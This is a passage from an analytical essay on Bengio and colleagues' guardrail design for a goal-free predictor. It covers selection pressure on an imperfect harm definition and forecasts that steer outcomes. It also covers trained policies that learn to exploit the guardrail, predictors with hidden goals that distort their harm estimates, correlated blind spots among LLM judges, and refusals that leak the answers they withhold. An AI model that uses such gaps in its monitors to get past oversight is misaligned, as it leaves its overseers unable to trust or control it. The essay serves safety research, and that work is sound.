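The wording of the harm event, *H*, can have gaps, just as the estimates can have errors. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of *H* an important and very difficult normative question. They say a definition of harm that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They do not think they need such a definition, because *H* affects only the gate and their analysis.

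This defence is sound for a single veto. Suppose *H* covers only human epidemics, and a laboratory asks which microbe it should use to demonstrate a new spraying device. The predictor's best answer is a harmless soil bacterium, and the gate releases it because it detects no danger to people. If the best answer had been a fungus that destroys wheat, the gate would have released that too, which would be a failure. But the omission of crop diseases from *H* would not have made the predictor more likely to choose the fungus.

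Now suppose the policy layer collects 1,000 suitable microbes and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk of a human epidemic. The soil bacterium has a tiny chance of infecting someone with a weak immune system. The fungus cannot infect people at all, so the system recommends it, even though it causes a crop disease. The definition of harm was good enough for a veto, but it leads to a harmful recommendation when the system uses it to choose among microbes.

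An imperfect *H* is therefore tolerable only while selection is weak. Bengio and colleagues ensure this in training by keeping *H* out of the predictor's reward, but not in the policy layer, where Requirement 5.19 allows *H* to be used to choose among any number of candidates.

### Choosing between two accurate forecasts

The policy layer sometimes has to choose between forecasts, even if its designers would rather it didn't. In the bank example from the previous section, forecasts of a 5% and a 90% chance of failure would each be accurate once published. If depositors stay calm whenever the published figure is below 20%, these are the only two accurate forecasts.

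The predictor cannot determine which figure the policy layer should publish. For each figure, it gives a single forecast of what would follow, but nothing in its training favours one outcome over another.

Under the lowest-harm criterion that Bengio and colleagues permit, the policy layer publishes 5%, which divides the odds that the bank fails by 171. This is steering in the ordinary sense, because the system compares two futures, selects the one in which the bank survives, and publishes the number that will bring it about.

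Picking one of two forecasts applies little selection pressure, because it can at most double that forecast's probability compared with tossing a coin. The effect is still large because the two forecasts lead to very different outcomes. A coin toss would give the bank a 47.5% chance of failing. Choosing the safer forecast reduces this to 5%, and a faulty criterion that chose the worse one would raise it to 90%. A limit on selection pressure is therefore reassuring only when the bad outcome was unlikely before the selection.

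Pressure also accumulates over repeated choices. Ten such forecasts have 1,024 possible combinations, and a consistent criterion can make one of them 1,024 times as likely as coin tosses would. The random walk used to explain the symmetry test is an extreme case, because every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is accurate at every step. If designers defined *H* as the marker being anywhere except +10, a lowest-harm criterion would make the policy layer steer the marker to +10. No consequence-invariant predictor can steer the marker this way, but the policy layer may do so if the criterion is written down and audited.

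Most people would probably accept steering that calms the depositors of a sound bank. Steering is harder to defend if the bank is already insolvent and a delay will only increase the losses, yet a criterion based on failure this month would still choose 5%. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of an election in which voters trust an AI so much that whichever candidate it names will win. Under a lowest-harm criterion, the wording of *H* would decide that election.

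The policy layer could avoid choosing between forecasts by refusing every question that has more than one answer that would be accurate once published. It could also pick one of those forecasts at random and let the gate decide whether to release it. Suppose a bank has an 8% chance of failing if the system publishes nothing, and the system is equally likely to pick a forecast of 5% or 90%. Publishing 5% would lower the risk, so the gate releases it. Publishing 90% would raise the log-odds of failure by 4.64, so the gate withholds it. The bank's chance of failure is therefore 5% or 8%, with an average of 6.5%. Always choosing the safer forecast would lower that average by only 1.5 percentage points, so in this case the veto provides nearly all the safety without a search for the best outcome.

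Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose another method, in which the AI predicts what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or does not affect anything else. This gives a single answer, so there is no choice between forecasts, but publishing the answer still affects the outcome. Here the answer is 8%. Publishing it would keep depositors calm and lower the true chance to 5%, so the forecast would be slightly too high. In a more nervous market, the chance without a forecast might be 30%, and publishing that figure would start a run and raise the true chance to 90%.

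### How the pressure can return

Even if a system starts with a single veto, its operators can add selection pressure later by tuning the rule on outcomes. A committee that lowers the cutoff after an accident adds only mild pressure, since it considers a few options and can explain its choice. The pressure is much stronger if engineers test 10,000 combinations of cutoff, floor and wording against a year of records and keep the one with the fewest recorded incidents. That search favours combinations that prevent harm, but also combinations that allow harm that goes unrecorded.

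Consequence-invariant training does not forbid choosing a cutoff by its results after release, because it applies to the predictor. Requirement 5.19 covers the policy layer, but its list of acceptable criteria does not mention such results, which a developer could read as a ban or as an oversight. Either way, an auditor who sees only the final rule cannot tell whether its designers considered three versions or 10,000.

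Pressure can also return when people select models by their results in use. The training requirement forbids such selection among checkpoints of one training run, but it doesn't cover customers' choices between products. If ten companies sell predictors and hospitals drop those that refuse most often, the ones still in use may include one that underestimates harm. Each round of selection can make a given kind of predictor at most ten times as common. If each new generation copied its weights from the predictor selected in the previous round, five rounds could multiply that kind's share by as much as 100,000. Training every predictor from scratch, which Bengio told 80,000 Hours his guarantees require, prevents flaws from passing through the weights, but companies would still tend to reuse the data and settings behind a product that sold well.

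The largest change would be to replace the written rule with a trained policy, meaning a learned system that selects actions to reach a goal. The agent that LawZero plans to build after the guardrail would include such a policy, trained to propose actions likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that such a policy might learn to exploit the guardrail. A policy trained separately and much smarter than the guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's restrictions. Records of past rejections would make this easier. He said there would always be a way around an imperfect guardrail in the fully adversarial case.

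One of his remedies is to have the predictor estimate how reliable its own harm estimates are, so that the system can reject proposals whose estimates are unreliable. This second veto helps, but a wide enough search can overcome it. Suppose it catches nine in ten of the missed hazards in the earlier example and removes them before the system picks the safest-looking answer. The chance of releasing a missed hazard then falls from 63% to about 10% with 1,000 draws, but returns to 63% with 10,000. Training a neural network can amount to a far wider search.

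Bengio's proposal therefore depends mainly on his other remedy. Developers would train the policy and the guardrail together, as one network answering different kinds of question, and would avoid optimizing the policy too hard wherever the guardrail is uncertain. This has the same purpose as a quantilizer's limit, but Bengio gave no figure for how much optimization is too much. He expects mathematics similar to that behind the predictor's safety argument to cover the trained agent too, but the 2026 theorem covers only the predictor behind a written rule.

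## One model as author and judge of a hazardous answer

People write the cutoff in the release rule, so it does not depend on the predictor. But the number that the policy layer compares with the cutoff does depend on the predictor, because the same network produces the answer and both harm estimates. The system therefore has no separate judge of the answer. A drug factory would have the same weakness if it set a strict limit on impurities but measured them with the instrument that controlled the mixing. A fault in that instrument could spoil a batch and also hide the damage.

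How much this matters depends on what the predictor gets wrong.

| Situation | Answer | Harm estimate | Result at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized hazard | Right | Right | Withheld |
| Unforeseen misuse | Right | Too low | Released |
| Missing fact | Wrong | Too low | Released |
| Hidden goal | Distorted where that serves the goal | Distorted to match | Released where that serves the goal |

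### What a second judge would add

The predictor recognizes the hazard in the virus question from earlier sections. It correctly puts the chance that change M works at 0.69, and correctly estimates that releasing this number would make an epidemic about ten times more likely. The knowledge that makes the answer dangerous also lets the system detect the danger. Adding a second judge doesn't help here if either judge can block an answer. If both must object to block it, a second judge makes matters worse, because a less informed judge could overrule a correct warning.

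As an example of unforeseen misuse, suppose a vaccine company asks whether a certain additive keeps a dried virus infectious at room temperature. The predictor correctly answers 0.9. It estimates that releasing the answer would raise the chance of an attack from 0.0001 to 0.00012. That is a rise of 0.18 in log-odds, below the cutoff of 0.5, so the answer is allowed. But the police know of a group that has been looking for such an additive. A judge with that information might put the chance of an attack at 0.0004, a rise of 1.39, and block the answer. A harm estimate is partly a forecast about people, so a predictor can be accurate about the biology and still get the estimate wrong. The policy layer could also fix this without a second judge by adding the police information to the context of the harm query.

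A missing fact is harder to deal with. Suppose a laboratory asks whether a standard heat treatment kills virus V. The treatment killed every related virus in the data, so the predictor gives a probability of 0.98. But V forms clumps that survive the heat, which nobody has recorded. If the system withholds the answer, the chance of an outbreak is 0.001. If it releases the answer, the laboratory will move treated samples out of containment, which adds 0.02 to that chance if the treatment fails and nothing if it works. The predictor puts the chance of failure at 0.02, so it estimates the risk on release at 0.0014. That is a rise of 0.34 in log-odds, and the answer passes. A judge who knew about the clumps might put the chance of failure at 0.9. The risk would then be 0.019, a rise of 2.96.

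The same false belief caused both the wrong answer and the low harm estimate. A second predictor trained on the same data would probably repeat both errors. If it also had the same prior, better training would bring both predictors closer to the same honest posterior, including where that posterior is wrong. Only a judge with other information would help, such as a technician who has seen the clumps.

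If a hidden goal made the predictor misreport harm, its answers would need a different kind of judge. A second predictor trained on the same data from a different random starting point would probably not share a goal that arose by chance. But both predictors might have the goal if a fault in the training procedure caused it.

### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor whose harm estimates need a second judge, and they do not call for one. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, puts an upper bound on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor.

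A predictor is defined as dangerous if using it behind the gate, rather than withholding every answer, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than the system-level risk limit. These log-odds are calculated from the honest posterior, so a predictor cannot pass by underestimating its own risk. Under this definition, a predictor can be dangerous without having a goal.

Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their probabilities are from the honest posterior. Training reduces the loss, so comparing trained networks with all untrained ones would mostly detect the gain in accuracy. Comparing predictors within a band shows whether training favours dangerous predictors among those about equally accurate.

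The theorem has two factors. Among randomly initialized networks, let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Before training, at most a share *R* of the predictors in any band is dangerous. Training multiplies that share by at most *C*, so afterwards it is at most *C* × *R*. Training also moves predictors between bands, but the overall chance of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of the bands' shares and cannot exceed the largest of them. The overall chance is therefore also at most *C* × *R*.

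Suppose *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, so the bound is one in a million. Suppose also that training ends 90% of the time in a low-loss band where 0.5 in a million predictors are dangerous, and 10% of the time in a band where 1 in a million are. The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is then 0.55 in a million.

The mathematics is simple, as Bengio and colleagues say, but it is difficult to show that the two factors are small. The theorem assumes only that *C* is finite and that training cannot reach a predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. If *C* were ten billion in the example, the bound would be 10, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

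Their case for a small *R* is the rarity argument already described, that few predictors with a given loss understate harm on many queries at once. An appendix puts this argument in geometric terms. In the simplest version, each predictor in a band is a direction in a space with one dimension for every independent way of being wrong. If 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter for the harm, they account on average for 1% of a predictor's squared error. If a dangerous predictor needs at least 5% of its squared error in those dimensions, the formula in the appendix puts the share of dangerous predictors in the band below 10⁻⁸⁹.

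That result assumes errors are spread evenly over all directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can collapse if harm-related errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalizes, because many predictors would then differ in those directions.

They argue that *C* is small because consequence-invariant training can favour dangerous predictors only if danger happens to be linked to something the training does respond to, such as accuracy or gradient size. They propose testing for such links by checking whether these quantities predict which networks in a band are dangerous. A red team could also search narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

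For readers who doubt the limit on *C*, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result. As a predictor approaches the honest posterior, the system becomes as safe as it would be with that posterior behind the gate. This result needs no assumption about *C*, but it doesn't cover predictors that stop training before reaching that posterior, as all predictors do in practice.

### Where the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ comes from

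Bengio and colleagues use the mental-health chatbot whose replies a guardrail would check to illustrate how rare dangerous predictors are. The harm event is severe psychological harm to many users who were healthy at the start. They suppose that this takes 100 critical turns with each of 100 users, and that the guardrail must wrongly approve the chatbot's reply every time. A dangerous predictor must then make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

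They say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure comes almost entirely from assuming independence. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band share a single misconception, that constant agreement is always good for a lonely person, and it leads them to approve all 10,000 harmful replies. The other 99% approve none. Each mistake still occurs in exactly 1% of the predictors, but the share that make all of them, and are therefore dangerous, rises from 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 100.

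This matters because the argument relies on coordinated errors being a sign of something improbable. But a shared misconception produces coordinated errors without any process having to plan or track them, because the same false belief affects every harm estimate that depends on it.

The theorem can accommodate this case. Bengio and colleagues count any systematic misreading that lets the harm through as part of the dangerous set, so *R* includes it. They also have reason to expect such predictors to be rare at low loss, because a misconception about lonely users would make the predictor's answers differ from the honest posterior on thousands of questions, which increases its loss. A set share of training also has to cover questions about the harm event. If the data contradict the misconception, further training should tend to remove it.

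It is less clear that training leaves the dangerous share of each band unchanged. Neural networks often learn simple shortcuts, and a plausible one is "a friendly reply is a safe reply". Training would favour this shortcut because it is usually right, even if no signal rewards harm. This would be the kind of accidental link that *C* is supposed to limit, and nobody has measured how common such links are.

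### Honest mistakes and knowledge without words

Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computation. In the heat treatment example, the honest posterior also lacks the fact about clumps and puts the chance of failure at 0.02, so the predictor can count as safe even though its answer leads to an outbreak.

A shortage of computation, by contrast, can make the predictor depart from the honest posterior. For example, the data may imply that V forms clumps, but only through a long chain of inference that the predictor fails to complete. If such departures raise the risk enough, the predictor counts as dangerous under the theorem, even though it only reasoned poorly.

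The predictor might also have relevant knowledge that does not affect its harm estimate. This is an instance of "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of making a model's outputs reflect what it represents internally, named after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. For example, a network might learn an internal feature that tracks clumping, because the feature helps to predict a laboratory instrument's readings, without connecting it to the statement "virus V survives heating". The argument for using one model as both author and judge is that the judge has the author's knowledge, but that knowledge does not help if the harm estimate doesn't use it.

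The Explainer handles part of this. When a source has claimed that V forms clumps, the Explainer must include the statement that V does form clumps among those the predictor rates. Because training penalizes inconsistent probabilities, a false harm estimate based on several such statements has to be consistent with the probabilities given to all of them.

This works only for knowledge that someone can put into words, as Bengio and colleagues concede. They add that hidden knowledge does not violate their definition of epistemic caution, which covers only stated probabilities. They also argue that the safety bound does not require fully solving this problem. In their view, hidden knowledge leads to harm only through a pattern of false harm estimates, and the bound already counts predictors with such a pattern. The safety case then depends again on *R* and *C*, which nobody can compute in practice.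 A second judge that sees only the answer and its stated reasons cannot recover the hidden knowledge either.

### Do models favour their own answers?

Since no goal-free predictor exists yet, the closest evidence comes from language models that grade text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it serves as a judge. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that, in experiments published in 2024, leading models could recognize their own outputs and favoured them. Models better at recognizing their outputs showed a stronger bias, and fine-tuning could increase both recognition and bias.

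Some of this apparent bias may be good judgment. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements didn't separate self-preference from real differences in quality. If a model's answers are better than a rival's in 80% of cases, an unbiased judge should prefer them 80% of the time, even if that judge is the model itself.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested three possible explanations for self-preference when judges apply written criteria. Using text from twelve models, it compared how each judge treated its own outputs with how it treated other models' outputs, and expressed the result as a ratio that is above 1 when the judge favours itself. One explanation was that judges prefer text they find predictable, but within the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems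 and 1.03 on health questions. Recognition mattered more, with the ratio reaching 1.88 on programming problems for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

The bias seems to depend heavily on the task, given the gap between 1.48 and 1.03. A goal-free predictor may not have this bias, because its training never rewards it for approving its own work.

Another mechanism does carry over, because it does not require favouritism. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues at Cornell (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. A model that checks its own answer against its own beliefs is the extreme case, since it marks every mistake it has made as correct. This happens with the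 heat treatment.

These studies measure judgments of quality or correctness, and judgments of harm may differ. A direct test would have several models answer hazardous questions, then have every model estimate the harm from releasing each answer. If models underestimated the harm from their own answers more than other models did, the design would need a second judge even when all the models were given the same facts.

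### How many hazards two judges would miss

Suppose the policy layer uses a second judge and withholds an answer if either judge flags it, and that each judge misses 1% of hazards. If the misses are independent, both judges miss the same hazard 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000 hazards.

If their misses have a correlation of *ρ* and each judge misses a share *p*, the joint share is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

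With *p* = 0.01 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.0001 + 0.00495, or about 0.5%. The two judges would miss about 50 hazards in 10,000, compared with 100 for a single judge and 1 for two independent judges. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they would miss about 11. A second judge with a correlation of 0.5 may still be worth having, since it halves the number of misses.

Adding a second judge also increases needless refusals. If each judge wrongly blocks 5% of harmless answers, two independent judges together block 9.75% of them. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they block about 7.4%.

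Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams to do the same job would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. The versions were individually reliable, but on 1,255 of the inputs at least two versions failed. That was far more than independent failures would produce, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence.

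Authors working separately made similar mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for all of them. Two AI judges face the same difficulty even if different companies build them, and they may also have learned from many of the same texts.

### Correlated errors between language models

Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. One of their datasets contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions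 both got wrong.

The link with accuracy is a problem for a design that depends on two highly accurate judges. It is also to be expected if good models trained on similar evidence reach the same conclusions, as two good approximations of the same posterior would.

Larger panels help less than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and the majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas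 equally accurate independent judges who all agreed would almost always have been right.

Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent votes would achieve. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. The votes showed a similar lack of independence when the models chose between two responses to a prompt, though the panel was much more accurate on that task.

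More recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 general comparisons between two responses. They were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Adjusting for each item's difficulty for smaller models hardly changed the correlation between leading models on the general comparisons.

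Using a different training run of the same model did not help much either. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. These were ordinary errors, so a second training run could still be a good defence against a hidden goal that arose by chance.

The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. This figure is low partly because the two groups have such different error rates, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for using a small model as the second judge. The six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong 11% of the time on average, and the small ones 34%. With error rates that far apart, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.49, even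 if the small model makes every mistake that the leading one does.

A more useful measure is how often the second judge is right when the first is wrong. The averages for the general comparisons, including a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, imply the following rates.

| Second judge | Right when the first judge is wrong | Wrong when the first judge is right, as a share of all comparisons |
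|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another company | 52% | 6% |
| Small open-weight model | 57% | 29% |

The small model corrects slightly more of the first judge's mistakes, but it raises about five times as many false objections. If either judge can block an answer, many of those objections would become needless refusals. Low correlation alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a judge.

These rates come from forced choices in which errors were fairly common. Nobody knows whether the correlation would be higher or lower for judges that miss only 1% of hazards. Their remaining misses might be random slips or the hazards that no available data reveal.

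Harm estimates are forecasts, so evidence about forecasting applies to them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The 0.77 figure overstates how similarly the models reasoned, because it compares each forecast with the same outcome. If two forecasters both say 50% for a series of fair coin tosses, their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. A better test for harm estimates would compare each judge with the best probability available at the time, which is much harder to establish.

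Another option is a judge trained to recognize harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that four such models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models and were better calibrated on material that did not overlap with their known training data. However, two of the four still missed many harmful items, with Llama Guard 3 missing 34.5% and ShieldGemma 50.2%. If the predictor misses 1% of hazards and Llama Guard 3 independently misses 34.5%, together they miss about 0.35%. That is a useful reduction, but these models classify harmful text such as abuse, and they may not flag an accurate probability about a virus because nothing in it looks abusive.

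### When the judge is weaker than the model

A separate judge may also be unable to recognize what it is screening. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can defeat outside filters in principle. Their main theorem covers filters that screen prompts before an untrusted model receives them, run significantly faster than the model, and cannot inspect its internal workings during use. If certain puzzles exist that are quick to create but slow to solve, a standard kind of assumption in cryptography, then there are models for which no such filter can tell some harmful prompts from innocent ones.

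A second theorem covers filters that screen answers, which is closer to what the release rule does. Here the filter may run longer than the model, within the usual limits of practical computation. Under the theorem, for any model there is another, about equally fast, whose answers are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. The result applies only where harm is hard to recognize from the answer itself, and Ball and colleagues note that filtering would be trivial otherwise.

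Both theorems show that troublesome models exist, but not that they are common. Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct behave in contrived ways, but argue that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks, and that some current models already behave deceptively in tests.

They also apply their results to the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, in which one instance could suggest experiments and a more powerful one could assess their safety. They argue that the stronger instance might still miss dangerous suggestions, and that there is no clear need for it if the first instance is as trustworthy as the proposal claims. They raise a similar objection to using Scientist AI as a guardrail on an agent. A guardrail much weaker than the agent cannot block every harmful prompt, and if the guardrail is as capable as the agent at a similar cost, there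 is no clear reason to use the untrusted agent.

The first half of this criticism is strong against an agent or a predictor with a hidden goal, because either might produce deceptive answers that a weaker judge cannot detect. A goal-free predictor has less opportunity to do this. Its main output is a single number, and a ten-bit number can carry at most ten bits of hidden information. But the system may also return the Explainer's supporting statements, which can carry much more.

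A trustworthy model can still need a second judge, because it can lack relevant information. The predictor in the heat-treatment example is trustworthy in the sense that it has no goal, yet its answer causes an outbreak. A second judge that is weaker in general but has information about the clumps would catch the error. The theorems do not rule this out, because no one has designed the answer to evade the judge.

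Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. In one respect, the 2026 design fits that conclusion better than a separate filter would, because the same predictor produces the answer and estimates its danger. Outside code handles only the cutoff and the decision. The predictor therefore never has to assess an answer that is beyond its own ability, but its blind spots affect both the answer and the estimate.

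### Choosing the second judge

For most hazardous questions, the predictor is probably the best single judge. Judging an answer about virus V requires knowledge of virus V, and a weaker model is likely to miss real dangers and flag harmless answers. Adding a separate judge, rather than replacing the predictor with one, preserves this knowledge as long as the new judge can only block answers, not overrule the predictor's warnings.

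A judge with different information from the predictor would add more than a second model from another company, which is likely to have much the same information. The judge could be a model trained on confidential accident reports, or a biosafety officer who reviews answers about dangerous viruses. The officer would be too slow to check every answer, so the policy layer could send her only those where the measured rise is close to the cutoff. She would also need a random sample of answers that the predictor rates as harmless, to catch the worst errors, where a missing fact can make the measured rise zero.

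To protect against hidden goals, developers could train a second predictor from a different random start and have it estimate the harm from the first predictor's answers. The policy layer would calculate the rise in estimated harm for each predictor and apply the cutoff to the larger rise. This would roughly double the training cost, and a fault in the shared training procedure could still affect both predictors.

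Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share before relying on their agreement. The same approach would work here. If two judges each miss 1% of hazards, a test on 1,000 known hazards should produce about five joint misses if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and most likely none if they are independent. But the test can only use hazards that people have already recognized, and judges may share more blind spots on unrecognized ones.

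## What a fixed rule outside the model leaves uncovered

A gate with perfect harm estimates could still fail. Its release rule applies to each answer separately and counts a refusal as safe. But a user can sometimes work out the withheld answer from the refusal, and anyone who has the weights can run the predictor without the gate.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose the chance of an epidemic is one in a million if the system withholds everything. The system then releases 1,000 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of an epidemic by 0.01. Every answer easily passes a cutoff of 0.5. If the increases simply add, they total 10, which multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and raises the chance of an epidemic to about 2%.

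All the harm estimates in this example are correct, and the gate applies its rule correctly 1,000 times, but the risk still grows. This is a problem for the argument that dangerous predictors are rare, which rests on the assumption that serious harm requires many mistaken approvals, as in the mental-health chatbot example, where the guardrail had to misjudge 10,000 replies.

The system-level risk limit, A_safe, which separates dangerous predictors from acceptable ones, applies to the total. Bengio and colleagues define that total as

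*a* = [ logit *P*(*H* | do(use the guarded predictor)) − logit *P*(*H* | do(withhold everything)) ]₊

Here *P* is the honest posterior. With A_safe set at 1, the 1,000 answers would exceed the limit tenfold. People have to choose this limit. Lowering it reduces the risk that an acceptable predictor may add, but also makes more predictors count as dangerous, which can weaken the theorem's bound.

The release rule does not enforce this limit, because the gate checks only the per-answer cutoff. In Remark 5.28, Bengio and colleagues therefore add to their safety argument the condition that a predictor exactly matching the honest posterior, running behind the gate, would keep the total rise within A_safe. They say that this condition does not follow from the per-answer rule, and that designers must check or assume it for each harm event and each deployment.

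If the condition fails, perfect training produces a dangerous predictor. Most predictors close to the honest posterior would probably be dangerous too, so the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band would be near 1, and the theorem would rule out almost nothing. The weaker result about predictors that approach the honest posterior needs the same condition. Designers could look for evidence on whether it holds by asking the predictor to compare a year of guarded operation with a year of silence, but that is much harder to forecast than the effect of one answer.

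### Risk budgets and the memory they need

According to Remark 5.28, designers should also establish how the individual increases combine. Adding them can overestimate or underestimate the total. If two answers state the same fact, the second adds nothing. But ten steps of a procedure may be dangerous only when combined, so the total increase can far exceed the sum of the ten measured separately.

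If designers can justify a rule for combining increases, and the number of releases is limited, they can divide A_safe among the answers. They can give each answer a fixed share, or keep a running total and stop when it reaches A_safe. The table applies both methods to the 1,000 answers, with A_safe set to 1.

| Rule | Answers released | Chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 0.5 only | 1,000 | About 2% |
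| Fixed share of 0.001 per answer | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Running budget of 1 | 100 | 2.7 in a million |
| Running budget of 1, reset daily for ten days | 1,000 | About 2% |

The running budget wastes less, because an answer about cooking should use none of it. But it requires very precise estimates. If the predictor understates each rise by 0.001, nobody would notice the error in a single answer, but over 1,000 answers the errors would add up to the entire budget.

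Random errors cause the opposite problem. The brackets in the release rule count any measured fall in risk as zero, so errors that should cancel do not. Suppose 1,000 answers have no effect on the risk, but the measured change for each varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. With the negative values set to zero, the average measured rise is about 0.004, so about 250 of these harmless answers would use up a budget of 1. Designers could keep the negative values in the running total, but a user could then earn credit for a risky answer by asking for answers that lower the risk.

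A budget also needs a memory, which has to be in the policy layer. Adding past queries to the context would help with the ten-step procedure, because once the system has released nine steps, the predictor can take them into account and estimate a large rise for the tenth.

A record of past answers would not by itself stop the slow climb to 2%, because the rule compares each new answer with the risk that earlier answers have created. After 500 answers, the chance of an epidemic is about 1 in 6,700, and the next answer again raises the log-odds by only 0.01. To detect the climb, the policy layer needs to keep a running total or compare the current risk with the risk under a system that had withheld every answer.

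Someone also has to decide whose answers share a budget. Separate budgets for each user fail if users pool what they learn. If everyone shares one budget, one person can use it up, and the system then refuses everyone else. Bengio and colleagues leave resets and changing cutoffs to future work. Their guarantee also covers only one predictor. If ten companies each stayed within a limit of 1 and the effects added up, the total could again reach 10.

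### What a refusal gives away

Ana asks a friend whether anyone is planning a surprise party for her on Friday. The friend truthfully says "no" if there is no party and "I can't say" if there is one, so Ana learns the truth either way. The release rule reveals the withheld answer in the same way when only one answer to a question is hazardous.

The friend could protect the secret by sometimes refusing when there is no party. Suppose Ana starts out thinking that a party has a 30% chance, and the friend refuses in a share *s* of the cases without one. After a refusal, Bayes' rule gives a party the probability

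0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*s*).

If *s* is 10%, a refusal raises Ana's estimate to 81%. To keep it to 50%, the friend must refuse 43% of the time when there is nothing to hide. The estimate stays at 30% only if the friend always refuses.

Researchers in database privacy ran into this problem with auditors, programs that answer questions about a confidential database but refuse when an answer would expose someone's record. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) pointed out in *Denials leak information* that the refusals themselves can expose a record. Shmatikov illustrates this with three secret numbers in the university lecture slides *Query Auditing*. A user asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. The auditor would have answered if the largest were more than 5, say 9, because the user could not tell which number it was. It refuses only when the largest is 5, since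 all three must then be 5, so the refusal reveals all three numbers.

A refusal can also reveal secret values later, when the user combines it with another answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the secret values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let a user narrow any value to a range of about 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two values, which tells the user that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. It then reveals that the second and third values add up to 50, so the second cannot be 99 or more. The user can now work out that the first two values lie between 0 and 1 and the third lies between 49 and 50.

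Auditors usually decide by examining past responses, according to *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, so they already keep the kind of record a risk budget needs. The second example shows why a policy layer should record its refusals as well as its answers.

### Deciding from the question alone

Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed "simulatable" auditing as a remedy. The auditor decides whether to refuse by a method that anyone could reproduce from the questions and answers so far, without seeing the data, so a refusal reveals nothing new to the user. In the example with three numbers, the auditor would always refuse to give the largest number after giving a sum of 15 because, as far as the user knows, all three could be 5. It would refuse even if the numbers were 2, 4 and 9, when the answer would be harmless.

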